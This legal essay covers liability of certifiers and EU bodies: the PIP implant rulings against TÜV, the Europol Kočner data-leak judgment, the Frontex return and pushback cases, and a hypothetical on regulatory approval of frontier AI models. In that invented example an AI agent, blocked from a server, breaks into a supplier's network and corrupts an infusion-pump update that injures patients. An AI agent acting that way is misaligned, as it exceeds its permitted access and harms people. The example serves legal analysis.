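A much larger group of women had sued separately. In January 2017 the Toulon court awarded about 20,000 of them €3,000 each, €60 million in all. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence, which had cleared TÜV six years earlier, found it at fault. According to the court's press release (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), TÜV should have noticed that the gel PIP bought did not match the implants it made. That should have led to unannounced visits, which the court said would have exposed the fraud. DW reported that more than 13,000 women kept their €3,000 and that just over 6,200 lost for lack of evidence.

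TÜV appealed, and its lawyers made some reasonable points. They said that matching gel purchases to production was complicated. An auditor would have to pick out one gel from the many raw materials PIP bought, count only the implants that used it, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. They said this made sense only if there was already a reason for suspicion. They also argued that from 2002 to 2007 PIP's implants ruptured no more often than those of other manufacturers, at a cumulative rate of about 0.04%.

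The Cour de cassation rejected this part of the appeal on 25 May 2023. Auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The court agreed that a year without gel purchases was an obvious anomaly, and that TÜV should then have visited without warning and could have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered. The court also upheld the liability of TÜV's French sister company, which had carried out audits as a subcontractor.

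The appeal court held TÜV responsible for implants that PIP sold from April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and, on the court's own findings, TÜV should have discovered it at the audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory, ruled for TÜV on the point, and sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon. A woman who received her implants in 2003 could therefore have the wrong gel and still have no claim against TÜV. Patients who took Mediator before July 1999 were in a similar position.

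Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the Cour de cassation also overturned a Versailles ruling against more than 200 women living in Sweden and sent that case to Lyon too. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that some claimants had permanently lost earlier that year, when the same court upheld rulings that their claims were inadmissible. The company expected that any judgment from Lyon could go back to the Cour de cassation.

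Awards have been higher where courts have assessed women individually. In February 2023, Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported that the Aix court had awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, an average of €16,555. In January 2024, Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reported another order, for more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Great Britain, an average of more than €16,500 each. The lawyers Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, cite two further Cour de cassation rulings, of January and June 2024, as confirming that the certifier can be liable for not making unannounced inspections, or inspections that the circumstances called for.

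### The same audits, different facts

The German and French courts interpreted the directive the same way but differed mostly on what they thought TÜV had seen. The German court told the Court of Justice that TÜV made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 and never inspected business records. The French judges found that auditors did check the purchasing department, and so had the evidence in front of them.

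*Schmitt* makes the duty to investigate depend on evidence, but it does not settle whether that means evidence the certifier noticed or evidence a competent auditor would have noticed. If only evidence the certifier noticed counts, a certifier can reduce its risk of liability by checking less, and a manufacturer that hides its fraud on audit days also protects its certifier. The French approach avoids both problems, at least where the records belong to a part of the business that the auditors say they checked.

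TÜV's objection still has some force, because the importance of the missing gel orders was easier to see after 2010 than during a routine audit covering many materials. But the gel was the main content of the implant, PIP had only one authorised supplier for it, and a year without any purchases was hard to explain. The French conclusion seems better on these facts, though it would be less convincing if the discrepancy had involved a minor component or a small fall in orders.

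### Claims against the French State

Women have also sued the State over the agency's supervision, under the same ordinary fault standard that applied to Mediator, but with much less success than against TÜV. In 2018, the administrative appeal court in Marseille rejected a claim because the claimant had not shown that the agency had reason to suspect fraud when she received her implants in 2006 (AP-HP, *Cour administrative d'appel de Marseille, 18 janvier 2018, n° 15MA04919*, 2018).

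A year later the administrative court in Montreuil became the first to find the State at fault, according to AP-HP (2019), but only for the period from April to 18 December 2009. According to the judgment of the Tribunal administratif de Montreuil, the claimant had received her implants in April 2005 and sought €24,120. The agency's delay in 2009 therefore could not have prevented her operation, though it might have delayed the removal. Even this limited finding of fault is doubtful. The administrative court in Besançon blamed the agency for waiting until 18 December 2009 to ask PIP for information after reports of problems that October and November, but the Conseil d'État held that this delay was not a fault.

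TÜV was more exposed to liability than the State because it had visited the factory regularly and had checked the purchasing records. The agency relied mainly on outside reports until it sent its own inspectors.

### What the EU changed

In 2013 the Commission responded to the scandal with a non-binding recommendation on audits, which Lexaris reproduces. The Commission noted that notified bodies interpreted their duties differently, and it set benchmarks for unannounced visits. The main reform was the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021.

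Under the regulation as adopted, a notified body must audit a manufacturer's quality system at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During that visit, it must test a sample of the devices or of what is on the production line. For the highest risk class, it must also test the approved materials essential to the device and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices. PIP would have failed that quantity check in 2004. Before designating a notified body, national authorities must also assess it jointly with experts from the Commission and other member states.

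These duties weaken the defence that worked in Germany. A certifier that never checks purchases of an essential material can no longer easily say that nothing aroused its suspicion, because it must check them even without suspicion. The words "where appropriate" leave some room for argument, but it would be hard to argue that checking purchases of breast implant gel was inappropriate.

The regulation is much less specific about compensation. Manufacturers must have "sufficient financial coverage" for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk of the device and the size of the company. They do not have to buy insurance, and a small company's cover may fall far short of the harm a dangerous device causes. Notified bodies must have liability insurance that reflects the risks of the devices they certify and the countries where they work. The regulation does not say whether a patient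 can sue these bodies, so national law probably still decides, as in *Schmitt*. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, does not make certifiers liable either.

### When the certifier acts for the Commission

PIP chose TÜV, signed a contract with it and received certificates in TÜV's own name. Under Article 75(1e) of the AI Act, the notified body instead tests on the Commission's behalf. Suppose the provider of the stadium system trained it on different data from what its documentation lists, the notified body missed a discrepancy in the records, as TÜV did, and the provider is bankrupt by the time the injured man makes a claim.

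If the EU is liable for the testing, he gains a defendant that will not become insolvent. This would matter most if the notified body were a small testing company whose insurance did not cover hundreds of claims. He would also have a better answer to the argument that defeated Schmitt's contract claim, because it is hard to describe testing as a private matter between the provider and the body when the Commission is legally responsible for it, even though the provider still pays for it. A ruling from the EU courts that the Commission is liable would apply wherever he lived, whereas the PIP victims' chances depended largely on which country's courts heard their claims.

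He could also lose the claim for ordinary carelessness that the French women had against the certifier. The body might argue that it was exercising the Commission's powers, so that only the EU is liable for its mistakes. National laws already contain rules of this kind. In Germany, a TÜV expert who carries out a compulsory vehicle inspection is performing a public function, so someone harmed by a careless inspection normally has to sue the federal state concerned.

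If a court accepted that argument, the man would have to meet the stricter *Bergaderm* test, and the discretion *Schmitt* gives notified bodies over how they inspect would count against him. Missing the gel purchases was enough for liability in France, but in Luxembourg the Commission could reply that a reasonably careful authority might also have missed them, as the General Court said of the mistake in Artegodan's case.

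The AI Act's insurance requirement helps him somewhat, since a body that could never be liable for these assessments would not need insurance for them. But in *Schmitt* the Court refused to infer a right to compensation from almost the same requirement, so he would still need a national law that lets him sue the body. France probably has one. In Germany he could rely on the 2020 ruling if the court accepts that the AI Act's testing rules are also meant to protect people like him.

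## Europol and Frontex: when an EU agency and a state cause harm together

No EU body took part in certifying the PIP implants, so the women had only national defendants to sue. When an EU agency and a national authority work together, a victim has two possible defendants but may be unable to find out which of them made the mistake, because they hold the evidence. The Court of Justice has recently dealt with this problem in one case about Europol, the EU's police agency, and two about Frontex, its border agency. The claimant against Europol did not have to say who was at fault, because of a special rule in the Europol legislation that the claimants against Frontex did not have.

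### The leaked messages

Slovakia prosecuted the businessman Marián Kočner for ordering the February 2018 murders of the Slovak journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová. A court acquitted him in 2020, but the Slovak Supreme Court overturned the acquittal in 2021 and sent the case back.

During the investigation, the Slovak police asked Europol to extract data from two mobile phones that supposedly belonged to Kočner, and handed over the phones on 10 October 2018. According to Europol, a staff member brought the investigators a hard disk with the encrypted data on 23 October, and Europol returned the phones in February 2019. From May 2019, newspapers and websites published material from the phones, including intimate messages between Kočner and his girlfriend. Both Europol and the Slovak police had held the data for months, so the leak could have come from either.

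Kočner sued Europol for €100,000, half for the leak and half for a Europol report that had linked his name to so-called mafia lists. The General Court rejected both claims in 2021. It held that he had not proved that Europol was the source of the leak.

He had relied on recital 57 in the introductory text of the Europol Regulation. Under that recital, Europol and the member state should be "jointly and severally liable" because a victim of unlawful data processing may not know which of them caused the damage. The General Court replied that a recital is not binding and that it found no such rule in the regulation's articles.

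### Two stages

The Court of Justice overturned the ruling on the leak in March 2024. The decision depended largely on Article 50(1) of the regulation, in the 2016 version that applied to the case. It entitled a victim of unlawful processing to compensation either from Europol, under Article 340 TFEU, or from the member state where the harmful event occurred, under that state's law. This could mean either that the victim must sue whichever of the two was at fault, or that the victim may recover the whole loss from either one.

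In its 2024 judgment, cited here in Spanish as *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Gran Sala)*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) chose the second meaning. A recital cannot contradict an article, but it can help a court choose between two meanings. The Court also relied on Article 50(2), under which Europol's Management Board settles disputes between Europol and the member states over "ultimate responsibility" for compensation already awarded. That procedure would have no purpose if each of them owed only its own share.

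Compensation therefore has two stages. First, the victim sues either Europol in the EU courts or the state in its national courts, and can recover the full loss from whichever is sued. Europol and the state then settle which of them should bear the cost, and the victim takes no part. The Management Board decides by a two-thirds majority, and the losing side can ask the EU courts to annul its decision.

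According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Data processing* (2024), the victim has to prove that unlawful data processing took place in the course of the cooperation and that it caused damage. The victim does not need to show whether the agency or the state was responsible, or sue both. The Court reasoned that a victim who had to prove which one was responsible could lose twice, because no court can hear both claims and each court might find the evidence against its defendant too weak. The parents in the hospital example face the same risk.

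The rule also limits Europol's defences. Europol argued that the law required only appropriate security measures, which it had taken, and that it had never had the data in decrypted, readable form. The Court did not examine whether this was true. Neither argument was a defence against Kočner's claim, though Europol could raise the point about decryption later, before its Management Board.

A defendant can still escape liability by proving that the damage had nothing to do with the cooperation, for example because it had an earlier cause. Kočner's second claim failed because the Slovak press had linked him to the mafia in articles from 2005, 2012 and 2017, before Europol wrote its report in January 2019.

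The ordinary conditions for EU liability still applied, including a sufficiently serious breach, but the Court assessed the breach without asking who had committed it. It held that the regulation gives Europol and the national police no discretion over whether to protect people's data from unlawful disclosure. It added that people usually do not know the police are processing their data, so they cannot protect themselves. It also noted that the intimate messages were unrelated to the charges against Kočner.

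The Court awarded him €2,000. The award did not cover some intimate photographs, because he had not proved that anyone had disclosed them. According to the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's summary, *CJEU Case C-755/21 P / Judgment* (2024), he and Europol each had to pay their own costs in both courts. After three and a half years of litigation, his costs may well have exceeded the award. The rule would be worth more to someone whose loss was large and easy to measure, such as a person who lost a job over leaked police data.

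The second stage also has weaknesses. The Management Board consists of one representative of each member state and one of the Commission, so other states hold most of the votes when Europol and a state disagree. Article 50 also does not say what happens if neither side wins two-thirds of the votes. These weaknesses affect Europol and the state but not the victim, who will already have received compensation.

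Article 50 could also help people when a national authority sends Europol bad information. *Europol charged by activist for violating fundamental rights*, an announcement by the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, describes a claim by its client Frank van der Linde. He says that in 2018 the Dutch police sent Europol data wrongly associating him with terrorism, and that Europol processed it without checking whether this was lawful. Under the regulation, the state that supplies data is responsible for the legality of the transfer, and Europol for its own processing. On the reasoning in *Kočner*, a claimant like him would not have to establish which of the two was responsible, as long as the processing was unlawful and harmed him.

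### A flight to Türkiye

Frontex helps member states control their borders and return people who have no right to stay. In a joint return operation, it might charter a plane and coordinate the flight, while national authorities decide who has to leave. The officers on board may come from several countries and take instructions from the host state, where the flight departs.

On 9 October 2016, a Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children, who had escaped from Aleppo (Rijpma, 2023), arrived on the Greek island of Milos. Five days later, the authorities moved them to a reception centre, where they said they wanted international protection. On 20 October, a Frontex-coordinated flight took them to Türkiye. Eurojus' *The Luxembourg Showdown* reports that they had believed they were going to Athens to apply for asylum. They later fled to Iraq, fearing that Türkiye would send them back to Syria.

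A state may forcibly remove someone only after issuing a written return decision, which the person can challenge. The family said Greece had never issued one. If so, nobody had properly considered whether returning them would break the principle of non-refoulement, which forbids sending people, directly or through another country, to a place where they face persecution or serious harm.

The family first complained to Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer, an independent official within the agency, in January 2017. The officer waited for the Greek police to investigate themselves, and in November 2019 told the family that the Greek authorities had finished but would not share their report because it was confidential. The officer closed the complaint in October 2020, and the family sued Frontex on 20 September 2021, a month before the five-year limit on claims against the EU ran out. Claimants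 can sue without using the complaints procedure first, and the family nearly missed the deadline by waiting for its outcome.

They claimed €96,212.55 for their expenses and €40,000 for their suffering. They had also taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, and Greece settled in February 2023 by agreeing to pay them €75,000 plus €1,500 for costs.

The General Court dismissed the family's claim against Frontex in September 2023. It did not examine whether Frontex had done anything wrong, because it thought that no wrongdoing by Frontex could have caused the damage. It reasoned that only member states can decide on asylum and returns, while Frontex provides technical and operational support without assessing the merits of those decisions. It also considered Greece solely responsible, in principle, for what happened on the flight, and attributed the family's later expenses in Türkiye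 and Iraq to their own choices.

If that reasoning were generally correct, an EU body could rarely be liable for its part in a composite procedure, because it could always argue that the state had the power to decide.

### The duty to check

The Grand Chamber set aside most of that judgment on 18 December 2025. It held that Frontex must verify that a written, enforceable return decision exists for everyone a member state wants to include in a joint return operation (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*, 2025, paragraph 102). The Court inferred this duty, which the 2016 Frontex Regulation does not state expressly, from several provisions. These limit return operations to people with return decisions and require Frontex to protect fundamental rights, particularly non-refoulement, in everything it does.

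Frontex argued that such a duty would take over a power that belongs to the member states. The Court replied that checking whether a decision exists is different from examining whether it is right. An official can ask Greece for six documents, one for each family member, without judging whether the family deserves asylum.

Frontex also argued that the duty of sincere cooperation allowed it to trust documents from national authorities unless it knew of clear reasons not to. The Court held that the duty does not allow Frontex "to escape the specific obligations" that the regulation imposes on it (paragraph 107). If anything, the duty meant that Frontex should help Greece respect fundamental rights.

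The Court did not decide whether Frontex may presume that a state's documents are correct, because Greece had never sent a list of people with return decisions. It had sent a list of people who had not applied for asylum, which did not show whether they had return decisions. If Greece had sent a list of people with return decisions and wrongly included the family, Frontex would have had a much better defence, and it is unclear whether Frontex would have had to ask for the decisions themselves.

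These limits make the duty easier to reconcile with the Artegodan case, in which the General Court partly excused the Commission because the flaw in the experts' reasoning was hard to find, whereas a missing document is easy to notice. The two rulings suggest that an EU body must at least check what it can without redoing the other authority's work, and that courts will be more forgiving of substantive errors that are hard to find.

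Suppose the Commission receives a notified body's report on the stadium system, and the report contains no results for dark-skinned faces. If the law or an applicable standard required those results, the Commission could see that they were missing without knowing how to test a face recognition system. If the report contained results based on too few photographs to be reliable, the Commission could more easily say that it had relied on experts. The Commission's position would be weaker than Frontex's in one respect, because Frontex could point out that only member states may decide on returns, whereas Article 75(1e) of the AI Act makes the AI Office itself responsible for the assessment.

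### Each for its own failures

The Court disagreed that Greece alone could be liable for a violation on the flight. Under the regulation, the host state is liable for damage caused by members of the teams operating on its territory, but Frontex remains liable for its own departments and staff. The Court therefore held that "the possibility of concurrent liabilities cannot be rejected a priori" (paragraph 127). Frontex draws up the operational plan, which binds everyone taking part. Its coordinating officer monitors how the plan is carried out and can tell the host state what Frontex thinks of that state's instructions. A failure in any of these tasks could have contributed to a violation on board, even if a Greek officer committed it.

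Concurrent liability helps the victim less than joint and several liability, which the family also asked for. The Court, citing *Kočner*, noted that joint and several liability departs from the general principles of EU liability (paragraph 85). It declared this part of the appeal inadmissible because the family had argued before the General Court only that Frontex was liable in parallel with Greece (paragraph 88).

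| | Europol, for unlawful data processing | Frontex, for a joint operation |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove about fault | Unlawful processing during the cooperation, whoever did it | A sufficiently serious breach by Frontex itself |
| What the victim can recover from the agency | The whole loss | The loss that Frontex's own breach caused |
| Whether the agency can blame the state in court | No, only afterwards before the Management Board | Yes |
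| Where the rule comes from | Article 50 of the Europol Regulation | The general rules on EU liability |

Suppose a family's loss is €90,000, and the General Court finds that Frontex's failures caused a third of it. Under concurrent liability, the family gets €30,000 from Frontex and has to claim the remaining €60,000 from the state. Under the Europol rule, it could recover the full €90,000 in either the EU or the national court.

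In practice the difference may be smaller, because a court cannot always divide a loss like this. If Frontex had asked for the return decisions, found none and refused to take the family, the family would not have been on the plane. A court could conclude that Frontex's failure, like Greece's, caused the whole removal. Frontex might then owe compensation for most or all of the loss, even without a rule on joint liability.

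The General Court will also have to consider the family's €75,000 settlement with Greece. The settlement covered both expenses and suffering, so Frontex can argue that the family has already received compensation for part of the same loss. If the full amount were deducted, at most €61,212.55 of the €136,212.55 they claimed would remain. The Grand Chamber mentioned the settlement only as background and did not address how far the rule in *Kampffmeyer*, under which the EU courts wait for the national case before fixing damages, applies when the state has settled.

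### Whether the failure to check caused the harm

The Grand Chamber warned that a duty to verify does not by itself establish causation (paragraph 111). The General Court must still decide whether Frontex breached the duty and whether the breach caused any of the damage. A claimant must show that the breach was the "determining cause" of the damage and that the damage follows from it sufficiently directly. It is not enough to show that the damage would not have happened without the breach.

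Causation could be the hardest part of the family's case. Frontex can argue that Greece chose whom to put on the plane and might have removed the family on its own flight if Frontex had refused. It can also argue that Greece might quickly have produced return decisions if asked. The family can reply that the duty to check exists to keep people without return decisions off these flights, so their removal is the harm it is meant to prevent. They had also said they wanted asylum, which would have made a hasty return decision difficult to defend. Their argument seems stronger, because if Frontex could defend itself by showing that the state would probably have acted unlawfully anyway, the duty to check would mean little in the cases where it matters most. But the Court has not said how the General Court should deal with what Greece might have done.

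A victim's choice can break the chain of causation, and the General Court had treated the family's move to Iraq as such a choice. The Grand Chamber held that the General Court should have asked whether the move was a reasonable response in the circumstances. Courts may expect experienced businesses to behave entirely rationally, but not a family that has fled a war and fears being sent back to it. The move could be reasonable even if the family had other options.

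This part of the ruling could matter outside migration law. Someone whom a faulty system wrongly identifies as dangerous might resign from a job or move house, and the EU body would argue that this was a free choice. The Court did not limit its rejection of business-like rationality as a general standard to refugees, although it stressed how exceptional their situation was.

The Court also accepted that Frontex might have to pay for the lawyers who helped the family with their complaints. The General Court had ruled this out on principle because the family could have complained without a lawyer. But the Court upheld the exclusion of several documents that the family had filed late, including one from Frontex that they had forgotten to include.

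### When the authorities hold the evidence

The Syrian family could prove that they had been on the flight, but Alaa Hamoudi had trouble proving that he was present at the events he described. He said that he landed on the Greek island of Samos with 21 other people on 28 April 2020, intending to apply for asylum, and that the police took their phones, drove them back to the beach and put them out to sea. They spent the night there, at first on a life raft without an engine, and the Turkish coast guard picked them up the next afternoon. Lawyers call this a pushback, which is when authorities force people back across a border without considering whether they need protection. Hamoudi also said that a Frontex surveillance plane had flown over them twice.

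He sued Frontex for €500,000 in March 2022. His evidence was his own statement, an article by the investigative group Bellingcat with two videos, and four screenshots from those videos. He asked the General Court to order Frontex to produce its internal reports on incidents in the area and to let him testify at a hearing. The General Court did neither and dismissed the case without a hearing because it found his evidence "manifestly insufficient" to prove that he had been there.

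On the same day as its ruling on the family's case, the CJEU (2025) set this decision aside. Normally a person claiming damages from the EU must prove the conditions for liability conclusively. But Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees the right to an effective remedy, requires a court to adapt the rules on proof if they make it excessively difficult or impossible for a claimant to prove their case. The General Court can order parties to produce documents and can hear witnesses. It may not reject a claim for lack of evidence that it could have obtained itself, unless it explains why the documents could not have made a difference.

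A claimant who asks the General Court to look for evidence must still provide at least some information showing that the evidence would be useful. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, explains that someone in Hamoudi's position needs only prima facie evidence, which makes the account credible unless someone disproves it. Frontex then has to answer that evidence, and the General Court has to obtain the relevant information from the agency. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025), says that the General Court should have examined the evidence in Frontex's possession.

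It makes sense to put this burden on Frontex. The police had taken Hamoudi's phone, and he had no access to logs of the plane's movements or to the agency's incident reports. He cited a leaked report by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, which he said found that Frontex had moved its aircraft to avoid witnessing incidents in the Aegean, and that Frontex officers had not reported some incidents for fear of retaliation from the host state. Frontex considered the report irrelevant because it did not show that Hamoudi was in the pictures. But if the agency could defeat a claim by keeping no record of an incident, it would have a reason to keep fewer records.

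The ruling makes the facts easier to prove, but Article 50 went further for Kočner by sparing him from proving whether Europol or the state caused the harm. Even if the General Court accepts that the Greek police pushed Hamoudi back to sea, he will have to show that Frontex broke one of its own duties, perhaps by seeing the boats and failing to report them, and that this caused his suffering. The pushback was already under way when the plane supposedly passed over, so Frontex can argue that a report would have come too late to prevent it, though it might have shortened his hours at sea.

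The man whom the stadium system wrongly matched with a banned supporter could use the same argument about evidence. The provider, the notified body and perhaps the Commission would hold the test reports. The Court based its principle on the right to an effective remedy, which belongs to everyone, and referred to any "party to the dispute" whose burden is excessive. But it described the use of these powers as exceptional. A claimant who could get the reports from the Commission on request, or through a national court, might not qualify, so the man would be wise to ask for them before suing and to keep any refusal.

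### What commentators make of it

Many reactions to the two December rulings were enthusiastic. In *Hearing of the Grand Chamber of the EU Court of Justice*, Prakken d'Oliveira, the firm that represented the Syrian family, calls the family's ruling a landmark and says it makes clear that Frontex must take its responsibility for human rights more seriously. eucrim's *ECJ Rules on Frontex Obligations in Joint Return Operations and Pushbacks* describes a strong signal, and Eurojus describes a clear shift in how the Court approaches the agency's liability. An April 2026 post on the blog EU Law Analysis stresses that the Court adapted the burden of proof even for Frontex's joint operations with a member state.

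Others pay more attention to what the Court left undecided. Another post on EU Law Analysis (January 2026) welcomed the Court's instructions to the General Court but noted that difficult factual assessments remain and that all three conditions for liability are still open. EU Law Live's *Addressing the Accountability Gap*, an opinion piece, praises the Court for recognising the importance of actions for damages as Frontex's powers grow, though its title ends in a question mark. The Court did not rule on joint liability, although de Coninck (2023), in *Europol’s Joint and Several Liability Regime*, had argued that the Europol and Frontex cases both showed an urgent need to clarify who is responsible when agencies and states violate rights together.

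The optimists are right that access to the courts has improved, but the sceptics are right that this does not guarantee compensation. Before December 2025, Frontex could defeat a claim by arguing that the state had taken the decision, or that the claimant could not prove what had happened, and the General Court would not examine Frontex's conduct. Neither argument is now enough. The General Court must look at the evidence, but it may still find that Frontex's failures did not cause the damage.

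The General Court does not appear to have issued a new ruling in either case by early December 2026. Neither Hamoudi nor the family has yet won damages from Frontex, more than ten years after the family's flight.

### Could the Europol rule apply elsewhere?

The reason given in recital 57 is that victims may not know who harmed them, which is true of many joint procedures besides police data-sharing. An EU agency and a state also have better access to the evidence than the victim does, and more time and money to argue about their shares of the liability. The GDPR similarly allows a victim to recover the whole sum from any one of several organisations responsible for the same unlawful processing of their data.

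Frontex objected that the General Court cannot make it liable for Greece's share without deciding whether Greece is liable under Greek law, which the EU courts have no power to decide. This problem did not arise for Europol, because the same EU data protection rules bound both Europol and the Slovak police, and the Court could find a breach without deciding which of them had committed it. The objection is serious, but it is weaker than it looks in border cases, since the Frontex Regulation requires both Frontex and the national border authorities to respect fundamental rights. It could also be weaker for AI certificates, because if the law sets out how the testing must be done, a court could find that nobody did it properly without first deciding whose job it was.

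The Europol rule is also easier to justify for a leak than for a joint operation, because a leak leaves little trace and usually only one of the two organisations is the source. In a joint operation or a certification, each authority normally has its own tasks and keeps its own records, so a court that obtains the files may be able to tell who failed. After *Hamoudi* the General Court has to try harder to obtain them, which makes a special rule somewhat less necessary. It is still useful where the records are missing or a state refuses to hand them over, as Greece refused to share its police report with Frontex's rights officer.

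The Court is unlikely to introduce joint and several liability without legislation. It could have left the question open when it declared the family's argument inadmissible, but it described such liability as a departure from the general principles. That remark did not decide the case, so a future claimant may still ask the Court to reconsider, as long as they raise the argument in their first application. A clause in the legislation would be far more reliable, but the AI Act does not have one.

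## A worked example: a frontier AI model approved jointly and then found unsafe

The AI Act's joint certificate covers a small number of AI systems and none of the general-purpose models behind them. Several proposals would require a regulator to approve the most capable models before release. An EU law requiring this would probably divide the work between EU and national authorities, as the rules on medicines and banks do. People harmed by a wrong approval would then face most of the problems from the earlier cases at once.

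### Proposals to approve models before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that governments might require a licence to release a frontier model widely. To get and keep the licence, a developer would have to meet safety standards, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities and letting outside experts examine it. The paper compared this with medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. It also considered a licence to develop a frontier model, because thieves could steal a model before its release and developers use new models internally first.

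The paper recommended licensing only for the riskiest activities and said that licensing might be excessive for 2023 models. It also warned that a regulator without enough expertise could fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, and that the rules could strengthen established developers.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme based on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new types of aircraft. A company would need authorisation before any training run above a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment for each one. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a "deployment card" with the conditions of release and the safety measures the company must maintain afterwards.

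The report admits that this would be hard to do for AI. Regulators would need a complete list of requirements that guarantee a model is ready for release, and reliable experiments to test each one. Companies might also use a model internally without permission. Without a complete list of requirements, injured people would find it harder to prove that an authority broke the rules.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the AI bills that members of the US Congress have put forward, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three members of the House, would place government testers inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their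 models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

An earlier Senate draft would have combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The bills differ on who does the testing, which in Europe also affects who is liable for it. The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models, while the other two rely on independent organisations, much as the AI Act relies on notified bodies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different blueprint, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a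 new industry of private assessors. It adds that the strength of an approval requirement depends on the agency's capacity to keep up with new models.

### What the Commission can do now

No EU institution appears to have formally proposed requiring approval of frontier models before release. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). LaCasse reported in *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities* that her plans included work towards stronger guardrails on frontier AI development. These political announcements did not include draft laws.

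The Commission instead supervises models that already exist. Its enforcement powers, which include restricting a model's sale or ordering a recall, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter, and it first used them that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information on safety, cybersecurity and copyright from leading developers, a few weeks after security incidents at several AI companies. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

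Today, someone injured by a frontier model could therefore only accuse the Commission of supervising too slowly. That claim would be hard to win because the Commission has wide discretion over when to use its supervisory powers. If the Commission had to approve each model, a court could examine a specific decision and the tests behind it.

### The example

All the facts and figures in this example are invented. An American company trains a frontier model and applies to release it in the EU, where a new law requires approval. The law also requires evaluators to test a model with the same tools its customers will have, including internet access. The evaluators are short of time and worried about accidents, so they test it offline. They mention this on page 40 of their report. The model receives approval on 1 March 2028.

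A firm that maintains hospital equipment builds an AI agent on the model. In January 2029 the agent cannot reach a server it needs, so it breaks into a supplier's network to get around the problem and damages an update for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients at a set rate. Two thousand patients in four countries receive the wrong dose and suffer lasting injuries. A newspaper publishes the evaluation report in June 2029, and the provider goes bankrupt the following year.

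### What the provider owes

The patients would normally start with the provider. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* notes that the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, "product" includes software. Manufacturers of defective products and of defective components are liable even if they were not careless. The patients could therefore sue both the maintenance firm, which sold the agent, and the provider, whose model was part of it. Each would be liable for the whole loss. If the provider is based outside the EU, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU is liable too.

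The patients have to prove the defect, their injuries and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If they show that their claim is plausible, a national court can order the provider to disclose evidence. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patients show them to be likely. This could easily apply to a claim about the inner workings of a frontier model. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

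The approval would not protect the provider much. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect, for example because the regulator had ordered it to remove a safeguard. Passing the regulator's tests does not prove this. The provider could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the provider or the evaluators knew, and a test with internet access was possible in 2028. Member states may also remove this defence for certain kinds of product.

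The provider also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the evaluators, because under Article 13 a third party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The directive's example is a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product, but the wording seems broad enough to include a careless regulator.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not property used only for professional purposes, so the hospitals could not use it to recover the cost of replacing their pumps. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it might not cover a frontier model that a developer simply published. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticised the draft for concentrating on material harm and neglecting bias and financial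 losses from faulty AI.

Anyone whose losses fall outside the directive must rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove that someone was at fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 and later withdrew, would have made this easier by letting courts, in some cases, order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Without it, a hospital suing the provider over ruined equipment has only the help with proof that its own country's law offers.

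Neither directive ensures that a provider can pay. The Product Liability Directive forbids national caps on liability but does not require insurance. Today's largest developers could probably pay €400 million, but a smaller company, or one facing similar claims around the world, might not be able to.

### Time limits

The patients have several possible claims, each with its own deadline. The one-year limit for suing the state is invented, because national laws differ.

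| Claim | Time limit | Last date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment of an EU approval | Two months | May 2028 |
| Damages from the state | National law (here, one year from learning that the evaluators skipped a test) | June 2030 |
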